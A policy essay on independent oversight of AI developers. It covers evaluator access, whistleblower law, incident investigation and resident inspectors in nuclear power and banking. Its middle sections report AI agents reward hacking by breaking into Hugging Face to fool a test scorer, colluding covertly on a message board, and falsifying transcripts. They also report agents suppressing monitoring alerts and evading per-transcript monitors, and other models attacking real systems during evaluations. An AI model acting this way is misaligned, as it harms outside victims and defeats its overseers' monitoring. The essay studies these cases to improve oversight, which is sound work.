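Even good publication terms can't stop evaluators from censoring themselves. OpenAI redacted non-public information from METR and Redwood's report on the Hugging Face breach, and the two organisations also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from the company. They told readers that the report omitted nothing else important to their conclusions. But they also said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted it. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". A legal right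 of access would help more than a better publication clause, because the developer could not respond to a harsh report by refusing the next visit.

### The evidence missing from METR's November report

In its study of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, METR had some of the four rights but not others. McCandlish said METR had "complete independence" to form its conclusions, and METR published its estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. But METR had submitted a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR wrote in a post reproduced by ETV Bharat that, as a result, "the public must rely on our judgment more than we consider ideal."

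McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks METR is worried about.

The second argument is serious, but it is stronger for some redactions than for others. If Anthropic had found that one way of organising AI agents accounted for much of its speed-up, publishing that finding could help every competitor within weeks. But METR said the redactions also limited how it could communicate more detailed estimates of the acceleration, and a competitor learns much less from the size of a speed-up than from its cause. Anthropic may still have wanted to keep those estimates private for commercial reasons, especially while it was preparing to sell shares to the public, but then it should defend the redactions on those grounds.

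Neither argument rules out showing the full report to a few more people. METR did a similar check in March, when it read the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6. Its review describes how it assessed the redactions against four criteria, including their scope. A second evaluator or a government institute could do the same for METR's 100 pages and publish a short opinion on whether the hidden evidence supports the conclusions. Readers would still have to trust somebody, but they would be misled only if both organisations made the same mistake.

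### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety and alignment: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during that investigation. He says OpenAI told him verbally, without details, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. In a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that "talking to METR was my job". He believes the real reason was that he had spent months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni says OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and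 implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denies.

OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the breach of trust went beyond what they described in their public letter. In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), the company denies ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns and agrees with the researchers that developers need to preserve the ability to monitor frontier models.

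Outsiders have little evidence to settle this. OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private, and Korbak says he received nothing in writing. A company may have good reason to dismiss someone who mishandles secrets, but it could give the same explanation if it wanted to get rid of a critic. Someone independent of management would have to read the files. The researchers addressed their letter to OpenAI's board members, its Safety and Security Committee and two advisory groups, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The public reply came from the company's research leaders.

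OpenAI's history makes staff more likely to suspect the worst. In 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper, whom Willison quotes, reported on exit agreements that barred former employees for life from criticising the company. Those who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity. Sam Altman later said that OpenAI had removed these clauses that May, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*.

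Employees need to know, before an evaluator questions them, what they can safely say. Developers could give staff a written list of forbidden topics and promise not to discipline anyone for an honest answer about anything else. Staff could still misjudge borderline cases, but they could cite the list to defend their answers.

### What whistleblower law protects

California's SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also offer them an anonymous internal channel. The listed recipients don't include journalists or evaluators such as METR. A safety researcher could therefore have better legal protection for reporting a danger to the state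 than for mentioning it to a METR employee working inside the company.

The law is also narrower than many staff might assume. An engineer outside the safety teams may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of suspected lawbreaking. That law may not protect an engineer who reports that a model is being trained with a badly designed grader, because this may be dangerous without being illegal.

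The EU's whistleblower directive goes further in one respect. It covers reports of breaches of the AI Act, and it can protect someone who goes public after the authorities have failed to act in time, or when the public is in imminent danger. It can also cover contractors. But someone working in San Francisco for an American company may find it hard to use, and most frontier training takes place in the United States.

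### Who has to act?

The developer's own managers can usually act fastest. An executive can remove an agent's permissions within minutes, while a regulator might need weeks to ask about them. But information inside a company can fail to reach the managers who could act on it. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed OpenAI's restructuring, writes that a team at OpenAI noticed agents from separate test environments communicating as the problems behind the July incident grew worse. The breach of Hugging Face still happened. An evaluator should know which manager must respond to an urgent finding, and by when.

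OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and Anthropic's board can overrule management if it does nothing. An evaluator's contract should let the evaluator take complaints directly to these directors, without asking the managers the complaints are about.

Regulators can force a company to act where they have the legal power, but confidentiality can keep evaluators from approaching them. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects individuals from liability under trade secret law when they tell a government official in confidence about a suspected violation of law. It doesn't cover dangers that break no law, so evaluators need a contract clause that lets them report serious risks to a named authority. California must also accept reports of critical safety incidents from members of the public.

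A state can also sue a developer. According to ITPro, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November, saying that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A lawsuit lets the state demand internal records, and a contract between a developer and an evaluator can't by itself keep those records from a court. But cases like this usually take years, and they begin after the harm.

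The public has the least direct power. Customers can leave, investors can ask questions and legislators can change the law. Boise State Public Radio reported that METR's November findings led some people in the field to call for new regulation. None of these responses would stop a dangerous training run within the week. Publication is more useful for problems that develop over months, such as an accelerating pace of research, than for an agent attacking somebody's computers.

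An evaluator whom everyone ignores can withdraw and say why. Withdrawing would attract attention, particularly if the company had advertised the evaluator's presence, but it would also end the evaluator's access, so METR would probably do it at most once at any company. A smaller protest, such as publicly challenging a redaction or documenting that management missed a deadline, is easier to repeat.

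### Should an overseer be able to halt training?

The terms that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in the autumn let evaluators investigate and report, but leave decisions about training to the companies. The main argument for changing this is that a developer bears all the losses from a pause, but might have suffered only part of the harm that the pause prevents.

Suppose a pause costs the developer $50 million and would prevent $10 billion of harm if a suspected fault is real. For society, the pause is worthwhile if the chance that the fault is real exceeds 0.5% ($50 million / $10 billion). If the developer would bear only a tenth of the harm, pausing saves it money on average only if the chance exceeds 5%. At a 2% chance, the expected harm is $200 million, but only $20 million of it falls on the developer, so a company that cared only about its own losses would continue. Companies also care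 about their reputations, and many of their staff care about safety, so the gap between the two thresholds may be smaller in practice. Competition could widen it, since a pause costs more when a rival keeps going.

Evaluators, by contrast, might stop training runs too often, because they lose nothing when a run stops and people would blame them if they let a disaster happen. They can also misjudge models, particularly unfinished ones. Managers might also show less to an evaluator who could shut down their most expensive project, which would make later problems harder to find.

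Halting a training run might also be the wrong remedy, because a finished checkpoint can do harm in internal use even if all training stops. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during evaluations, so halting training alone would not have stopped them. A power to suspend the agents' access to tools would have been more useful in that case, and much easier for the company to comply with.

A short hold deals with several of these objections. An evaluator could stop a specified activity for 72 hours by giving written reasons. The hold would then end unless the company's independent board committee, or a regulator with the legal power, extended it. Developers save checkpoints during training, so a run can usually resume from close to where it stopped. Six mistaken holds on the same run in a year would delay it by 18 days, or about 5% of the year, and a contract could allow fewer holds. The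 committee might side with management every time, but it would have to decide while there was still time to prevent harm, with the evaluator's reasons in front of it.

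## What can an investigation after an incident establish?

OpenAI's staff had a chance to stop its agents two weeks before they attacked Hugging Face. On 27 June 2026 a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation in which agents were leaving messages for one another. According to OpenAI's technical report on the breach, the on-call staff advised that the run could continue. A week later the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI closed off the access they had gained and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. Its incident response leaders did not yet realise how much the messages mattered, and the next day agents set up a new message board.

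OpenAI connected these events only after the attack. Someone investigating a known incident can work backwards from it and has a good idea which records to ask for, whereas the staff who saw the alert in June had to guess whether it mattered.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves the first note asking other agents for help |
| About 26 May | An internal team at OpenAI notices messages between agents and forbidden internet access |
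| 27 June | The security alert; the run continues |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was responsible |
| 20 July | OpenAI links the attack to its own agents |
| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly |
| 29 July | METR and Redwood Research begin an outside investigation |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its report; METR and Redwood publish theirs |

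OpenAI made the link nine days after the attack began, but 55 days after its own team had noticed the messages. That team had looked early enough and had seen the right evidence. Detection failed at the last two of its five steps, recognising the problem and getting the finding to someone who would act on it.

### Matching the records

Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It had also reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) describes, but did not learn from them whose agents were involved. On 17 July OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

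Another alert, on 19 July, led OpenAI's responders to files that the agents had stored outside the company. The files contained Hugging Face credentials, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. Hugging Face had records of the attack but did not know who the attacker was, and OpenAI had the attacker's files but did not know of a victim. They solved the case quickly because they were willing to share what they had found. Two companies that feared a lawsuit might not have shared their findings, and an official investigator with a right to both sets of records could then have compared them.

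### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI ran its own investigation with help from outside lawyers and the security company CrowdStrike. The separate outside investigation had three members, two from METR and one from Redwood Research. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that their planned two-day visit became three visits totalling six days because OpenAI invited them back twice to deal with gaps in the evidence.

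Those extra visits made the report much better. At first the team had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. The team could learn little from these about agents that used the message board but took no part in the attack. On the third visit OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, found by a simple search for any agent that had used the main board. After removing the overlap, the team had about 1,300 transcripts, along with more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. It also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

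To test whether the new set was complete, the team took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. It estimated from this sample that the agents in its set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages, and that the set covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Other investigators could use the same check wherever two systems have separately recorded the same events.

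OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed seven questions with the team. The agreement left out the messages in May, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, the quality of the company's safeguards and how it handled the incident. It also left out how training had produced the behaviour, which other developers would most need to know.

OpenAI's report does address training. The company searched millions of past runs and found that agents had sometimes earned high scores by probing systems they were not supposed to use. This probing increased during one of the training runs behind the main model. The explanation fits the facts well, but METR and Redwood did not check it, and they did not see the report before it came out.

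Agents could also tamper with some of the evidence. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had deliberately falsified. All the cases the team found were small, obvious tests, but better forgeries would have been harder to spot. By 19 July, agents had also gained administrator access to the system that held the message board, which OpenAI copied the next day. The team thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages in any way that mattered, but could not rule it out. A developer could avoid this doubt by copying its logs, as they are written, to a system that no agent can reach.

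GPT-5.6 Sol, the AI model that did most of the investigators' reading, was also the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless description, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The team saw no sign that the model was lying to them, but they were not confident they would have noticed.

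### What the agents wanted

Early accounts said that the agents had looked for answers to a test. Fortune (2026) reported on 29 July that they had searched Hugging Face's datasets for solutions that would let them pass. Wijk and colleagues concluded that most of the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must retrieve a hidden piece of data by exploiting a specified flaw in a program. Some of the tasks appear to be impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden data without doing the task. But they had read the research paper that describes the test, and they believed that the scorer would study their transcripts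 and reject an answer they had reached the wrong way. They attacked another company largely in the hope of fooling this check. OpenAI had not set one up, so the agents could have submitted their answers for full marks without the attack.

The evidence on motive is reasonably good but not conclusive. An AI reviewer examined 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. It judged that 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. It named the scorer as the main motive for about 60 agents and solutions or records for about 30. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully and thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart. But OpenAI's report, published the same day, says the agents were trying to find solutions online.

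Why the agents broke out affects what a developer should fix. If they did it only to get answers, moving the answers out of reach would remove much of the incentive. If they did it to deceive the scorer, they would still have a reason to break out even with the answers gone, and removing the impossible tasks, or rewarding a model for reporting that a task can't be done, would help more.

The investigation also showed how far the agents had worked together. OpenAI had tried to isolate them from one another, but about 1,200 used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. One agent handed out roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments for the others. A monitor that reads one transcript at a time could easily miss this pattern,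 because each agent carried out only part of it.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and a few held back from particular steps. But in all the transcripts, the reviewers found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did so.

### Breaches that nobody had noticed

Anthropic began reviewing its past cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's public statement. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it stopped all such evaluations that day and had found all three breaches by 24 July. The earliest dated from April.

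The three cases involved six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed, or about one in 23,500. An auditor who read 1,000 runs at random would have had roughly a 4% chance of finding any of the six. The victims that Anthropic could reach had not noticed the attacks either. The models had got in by basic methods such as guessing weak passwords, and an organisation with weak passwords may well have weak monitoring. A developer that waits for victims to complain will therefore tend to miss attacks on the organisations least able to protect themselves.

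All three cases had the same cause. The evaluations ran in environments belonging to Irregular, an outside testing firm. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Three different models, each working on a different exercise, treated real systems as part of a simulation. Someone who examined only one case might have blamed the model or the wording of the exercise. Comparing all three made the shared environment much easier to see.

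A testing firm can make the same mistake with every client, and no client can see the others' records. Meta and Google have also disclosed that their models carried out similar attacks, according to TRT Haber's *California, Hugging Face saldırısı nedeniyle OpenAI'a dava açtı*. A public body that received reports from every developer could check whether the incidents involved the same contractor or software.

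Anthropic regards its cases as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. The misconfiguration is only part of the explanation, because Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the system was real and carried on, whereas the newest of the three models stopped once it had evidence that its target was real. Anthropic warns against reading much into a comparison of three incidents. Anthropic also has an interest in the operational explanation, which makes independent review important. It was discussing one with METR that would include all the transcripts and the ability to run the relevant models, which METR did not have for the main model in the Hugging Face case.

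Anthropic's review found previously unnoticed cases of a problem that OpenAI had just disclosed. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for models that had reached the internet. This search was possible because internet connections leave a trace. If a model had instead spent the spring making safety research slightly worse, there would have been no victim and no obvious search to run. The review also could not undo what had already happened. By July, the models had taken credentials from real companies and read several hundred rows of one organisation's data.

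### Records that have to exist first

Both companies could look back for months because they had kept their logs. If Anthropic had deleted its logs after 90 days, it would have lost the records of any breach before 24 April.

Existing law does little to ensure that developers keep the records an investigation would need. The EU's AI Act will require logs to be kept for at least six months for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that employers use in hiring, but this requirement does not clearly cover a developer's test runs. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models asks companies to keep their documentation of a serious incident for five years. California's SB 53 requires developers that publish a redacted safety document to keep the unredacted text for five years. None of these rules clearly requires a company to keep the raw transcripts of its internal agents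 before it knows that something has gone wrong.

The power to demand evidence does not help investigators if the evidence no longer exists. In January 2024, a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight. The cockpit voice recorder kept only the latest two hours of sound and recorded over the accident before anybody secured it. Boeing could not find records of the work on the panel at its factory, and its security video from that period was gone because the company kept video for only 30 days. Congress then required airliners to carry recorders that hold 25 hours of sound.

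### The National Transportation Safety Board

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated that accident, is the usual model for proposals to investigate AI incidents. It has about 400 staff and investigates civil aviation accidents and serious accidents in other kinds of transport. Congress separated it completely from the Department of Transportation in the 1970s because a regulator's own mistakes may contribute to a crash. The president appoints its five members with the Senate's consent, and no more than three may belong to the same party.

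The board can enter an accident site, take possession of recorders and issue subpoenas. It invites the airline and the manufacturer to lend it engineers, since they know the aircraft best, but keeps their lawyers and insurers out. It determines the probable cause but does not assign legal blame, and nobody may use its final report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. It makes its recommendations public but cannot enforce them, though the Secretary of Transportation must respond within 90 days to those addressed to the department.

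| | NTSB | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | California's Attorney General |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides the scope | The board | OpenAI, in agreement with the investigators | The Attorney General, within the law |
| Evidence | Can compel it | Whatever OpenAI shared | Can compel it |
| Blame | Assigns none | Assigned none | Seeks penalties |
| Publication | Full report and recommendations | Report after OpenAI's redactions | Court filings |
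| Usual time | One to two years | Four weeks | Often years |

According to The Decoder, METR has proposed a lighter approach in which AI companies log incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst of them, or at least review the company's own investigation. Companies could start without waiting for a law. But a company would still decide whether to invite outside investigators and what to leave out, as OpenAI did with the events of May.

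A statutory board could open an investigation whenever an agent got into another organisation's systems without permission, with or without the developer's agreement. It would have trouble finding staff, because the NTSB has more than ten times as many people as METR. It could borrow specialists from METR and the developers, as the NTSB borrows engineers, as long as the board itself wrote the report. It would also have to work quickly, because an explanation that arrived two years later would describe models that nobody used any more. The NTSB normally publishes preliminary facts after about a month, which is roughly how long METR and Redwood took.

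The bigger difference is that an AI board would hear about many incidents only if developers reported them, whereas a plane crash is hard to miss.

### Reporting deadlines

| Rules | Deadline for telling the authorities |
|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours |
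| EU code of practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

Some of these rules may not have covered the Hugging Face breach. SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident mostly depends on death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has come about. It also includes a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Lawyers could dispute whether this covers agents that were trying to deceive a scorer. The EU's rules mainly cover models on the market, but about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

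The date from which a reporting deadline runs matters at least as much as the deadline's length. If OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, it met every deadline in the table by going public a day later. Responders had connected the alert with the evaluation on 27 June, but did not think that they had an incident to report. If that date counts as the discovery, a 72-hour report would have been due on 30 June, eleven days before the attack, and a 15-day report on 12 July, in the middle of it.

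Legislators could reduce this problem by listing specific events that a developer has to report, such as an agent reaching the internet from a closed test or gaining administrator access, so that staff would not need to judge how serious an event was. The authorities would receive many reports that required no action, but that would be acceptable if a few arrived before the harm. Developers should also have to warn victims, since a report to a state agency would not by itself have alerted Australia about its Medicare portal.

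### California's lawsuit and the cost of candour

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the breach in September and then served OpenAI with a subpoena, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He can therefore demand records that METR's agreement did not cover, such as those about the 27 June decision to let the run continue. OpenAI might still withhold CrowdStrike's analysis by claiming legal privilege, since OpenAI's report says that CrowdStrike was there to assist the company's outside lawyers.

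Bonta announced his suit on 16 November and called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he said, OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI developer has found, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The complaint gives only the state's side, and no court had ruled on its claims when the suit was filed.

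Much of the state's case draws on OpenAI's own disclosures. The state's count of more than 80 incidents comes from OpenAI's reports to the Attorney General, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The complaint also cites OpenAI's admission in early October that internal agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. Lawyers at other companies will have noticed that a developer that had never searched its logs would have had much less to disclose.

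The fines alone are unlikely to be a deterrent. The state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, but a court could count violations differently. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and change how it operates. Those remedies could cost far more than the fines, as could years of litigation.

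Liability also benefits safety, because a company that expects to pay for the damage its agents do has a reason to build better test environments. Hugging Face did not agree to bear the risk of OpenAI's experiments. Staying silent carries legal risk too, since a large developer can be fined for failing to report an incident covered by SB 53, and concealment tends to look terrible in court. Even so, a cautious lawyer has grounds under the present arrangement to advise against an open-ended search of old logs, the kind of search through which Anthropic found its three breaches.

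Aviation has dealt with this conflict partly by separating the safety investigation from the lawsuit. Victims can still sue an airline and use the underlying facts, but not the NTSB's conclusions. Pilots can also report their own mistakes confidentially to a scheme run by NASA, and those who report an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the regulator. A similar rule for AI might reduce the penalty for a developer that found a breach itself and promptly told both the authorities and the victim. The aviation scheme does not protect pilots who commit deliberate violations. California alleges that OpenAI kept testing even though it knew its safeguards were inadequate. If the state can prove that, a similar rule would probably not have helped the company.

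## What do resident inspectors in nuclear power and banking catch?

Anthropic defends its embedded evaluators by comparing them with the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. According to Clubic, it argues that a big bank knows its own risks better than any outsider does, so examiners have to work inside it to spot dangerous risks in time. Anthropic admits that the parallel is imperfect. Nuclear power, which has had resident inspectors for nearly half a century, offers another. In both industries, resident overseers have often known about problems early, but they have had more trouble understanding those problems and making the company act.

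### Inspectors at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) launched its resident inspector programme in 1978, the year before the Three Mile Island accident. In December 2022 it had about 150 resident inspectors, with at least two at each power plant and others at fuel factories and construction sites. On an ordinary day they visit the control room, read the operators' logbook, watch tests and repairs, and check whether the company has fixed the problems it has recorded. They also hear safety concerns from employees.

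A federal rule, reproduced by FindLaw, requires the company to give NRC inspectors "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", once they have passed the identity and safety checks. The company must also provide an office, and the NRC supplies the furniture and telephones.

Residents are generalists, and specialists from the NRC's regional offices cover subjects such as fire protection and security. *Reactor Inspection Basics*, an older NRC page, says these specialists might make 10 to 25 routine inspections a year at each plant. The agency also tries to stop companies from predicting when inspectors will be watching. At fuel factories, the NRC's *Fuel Cycle Resident Inspection Program* (2026) requires at least 50 hours of inspection a year on nights, weekends or holidays, and tells inspectors to avoid a regular pattern.

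Resident inspectors' training has not always matched the reactors they inspect. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders* describes a recruit who did very well in a course on one type of reactor and then went to a plant with the other type. The post also discusses an audit in which the NRC's inspector general found that residents felt they needed better technical support.

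### Davis-Besse

In early March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio were repairing a cracked nozzle, one of the tubes that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel, when it tipped to one side. Next to it they found a pineapple-sized cavity where acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless steel lining remained, and it was bulging and cracked. If the lining had given way, cooling water would have escaped, and the reactor core would probably have melted if the back-up systems had then failed. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by the investigative arm of Congress, calls this the most serious safety issue in the US commercial nuclear industry since Three Mile Island.

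The cooling water at plants like Davis-Besse contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. Water had leaked through cracks in the nozzles, and the acid it carried corroded the lid. An NRC team concluded that this had gone on for at least four years, with resident inspectors at the plant throughout.

The inspectors had seen many signs. The table draws on GAO's report and the NRC's own *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*.

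| Sign | What changed | Explanation at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Unexplained loss of cooling water | From about 0.06 gallons a minute to as much as 0.8 in 1998, then 0.15 to 0.25 after a repair in 1999 | A leaking relief valve; below the limit of 1 gallon |
| Boric acid in the air coolers | Seldom needed cleaning before 1998; 28 cleanings from late 1998 to May 2001 | The valve, and leaking joints above the lid |
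| Clogged filters in the radiation monitors | Monthly replacement before late 1998, then sometimes daily | The same |
| Rust in those filters | Appeared in May 1999 | Unknown |
| Red-brown deposits around the lid | About 15 gallons in April 2000 | Leaking joints; the company would clean it up |

The last sign was the clearest, because pure boric acid is white and the colour came from rusting steel. A company official told GAO that he had shown one of the two residents a report with photographs of the deposits. The inspector did not remember this, but said he would not have thought the condition significant. The senior resident told the NRC task force that he had known about acid on the lid and remembered white crystals, but not many. He did not investigate or tell his supervisor. He trusted the company to deal with it, partly because he had reviewed its acid control programme favourably the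 year before. The company restarted the reactor without removing all the deposits, although its records indicated that it had removed them all.

Each sign had a harmless explanation, and inspectors mostly considered them one at a time. Suppose the chance of a serious leak starts at 1%, and each of three signs is five times as likely with a serious leak as without one. One sign raises the chance to about 5%, which a busy inspector might reasonably leave for later. If the signs are independent, all three together raise it to about 56%. These numbers are illustrative, but the NRC task force reached a similar conclusion about the real evidence. Working out what was happening required connecting the years of unexplained leakage with the rust and with the acid that the company had found at three lid inspections in a row. The residents knew most, and possibly all, of this by the spring of 2000.

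Detecting the problem also required someone to doubt the company's explanation for the leakage. In 1999 the company's staff had inspected the joints they blamed and found no leaks, but many of them kept blaming the joints. The NRC did not challenge them on this.

The signs reached the regional office. The residents' supervisor there kept a daily logbook that mentioned the clogged filters and dirty coolers many times over about three years, and he normally raised such matters at a morning meeting that senior managers attended. Most of those managers later said they did not recall hearing about them. Some people elsewhere in the NRC knew of tests in which leaking acid had corroded steel at up to four inches a year, but they were not talking to the people who knew about the rust. At that rate, acid could get through the lid of the Davis-Besse reactor in about 20 months.

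Staying within the leakage limit was falsely reassuring. After the 1999 repair, the plant lost water at two and a half to four times the old rate, but never at more than a quarter of the rate the rules allowed. A rule requiring an explanation whenever the rate doubled would have forced somebody to keep looking. From the spring of 2000, a new inspection system also restricted written reports to issues of more than minor significance, and the leakage no longer appeared in them.

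These problems were made worse because the NRC regarded the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, as a good performer and gave more attention to other plants in the region. According to GAO, the regional post of senior project engineer for Davis-Besse was vacant for most of the year to June 1998 and again from September 1999 to May 2000. The second vacancy covered the outage in which the company found the red-brown deposits.

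Visiting specialists did no better. In April 2000 an inspector from outside the plant watched tests on a weld on the lid, the same week the company filmed heavy deposits there. The inspector later could not recall seeing any acid. In 2001 a team came to examine how the company dealt with its problems. The plant produced thousands of problem reports a year, so the team chose which ones to review from a list of short summaries. The summary of the crucial report mentioned acid leaking from some holes but not its colour or amount, and the team did not choose that report. Nobody at the NRC had suggested that the team look at the leakage.

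Comparing plants eventually led to the discovery. In spring 2001, the operator of the Oconee plant in South Carolina found dangerous cracks in its nozzles. The NRC then asked the operators of similar reactors to inspect theirs by the end of the year or justify waiting. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until the end of March 2002, but it and the NRC agreed on mid-February. The NRC's preliminary estimate was that the lid could have lasted another 2 to 13 months after that. The NRC's request concerned cracks, and the workers who found the cavity had not been looking for one.

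This is only one case, and people study it because it went badly, so it cannot show how often residents miss serious problems. Their successes attract less attention. In December 1998 an NRC inspector at the same plant questioned the company's plan for a leaking valve, which did not include removing the insulation to check for corrosion. The company changed the plan and found a second leak that ran three-quarters of the way round a joint. The inspection report praised the company's efforts, but its summary did not mention that the NRC had prompted them, so anyone counting the programme's catches from those summaries would have missed this one.

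### Examiners at banks

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency assign permanent teams of examiners to the largest American banks. Some examiners have worked from desks inside the bank. They read internal risk reports, meet managers regularly and examine particular business lines in depth, and the law entitles them to see the bank's records. When they find a weakness, they formally require the bank to address it, and they can follow up with a binding order. Their findings and ratings are confidential, so the public mostly hears about their work after a bank has failed.

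Banking has better statistical evidence than nuclear power, because there are thousands of banks and supervisors rate them all. Three studies use accidents of history or administration to measure the effects of supervision. No regulator has run the ideal experiment, which would place resident examiners at some large banks and not at others.

John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche, in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (2021), studied a sudden loss of examiners. In 1983 the office that supervised savings and loan associations in several southern states moved from Little Rock to Dallas, and most of its supervisory staff did not go. Examinations became much less frequent, although the rules stayed the same. Associations in the district then took more risks than similar ones elsewhere, and more of them failed. Property and oil prices in Texas also collapsed that decade,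 which makes the comparison harder, but the study tries to allow for local conditions. The result suggests that much of the value of examiners comes from what their presence deters companies from doing.

More attention from supervisors seems to help even where supervision is already working. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) used records of how Federal Reserve supervisors spent their time. The largest banks in each of the Fed's 12 districts receive extra attention, so a medium-sized bank can get more supervision in a district of small banks than an almost identical bank gets in a district of large ones. The banks with more attention had less risky loans and less volatile results, without growing more slowly or earning less. All three researchers worked at the New York Fed, which has an interest in that conclusion. The study also measures ordinary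 risk, and extra hours may do less to prevent a rare disaster of a kind that supervisors do not expect.

The third study, *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), by Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca and colleagues, found that a bank's rating depends partly on who examines it. State and federal supervisors take turns examining many state-chartered banks, on a timetable the banks do not choose. Under the same rules, federal supervisors downgraded the same banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did. State supervisors' leniency was associated with higher rates of bank failure, so the federal supervisors probably had good reason to be stricter. The study covered periodic rather than resident examinations, but if a single resident team became lenient, there would be no second set of ratings to reveal it.

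### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023, the day after its customers withdrew about $42 billion. It had roughly tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, largely on deposits from technology companies, and had put much of the money into long-term bonds that lost value when interest rates rose.

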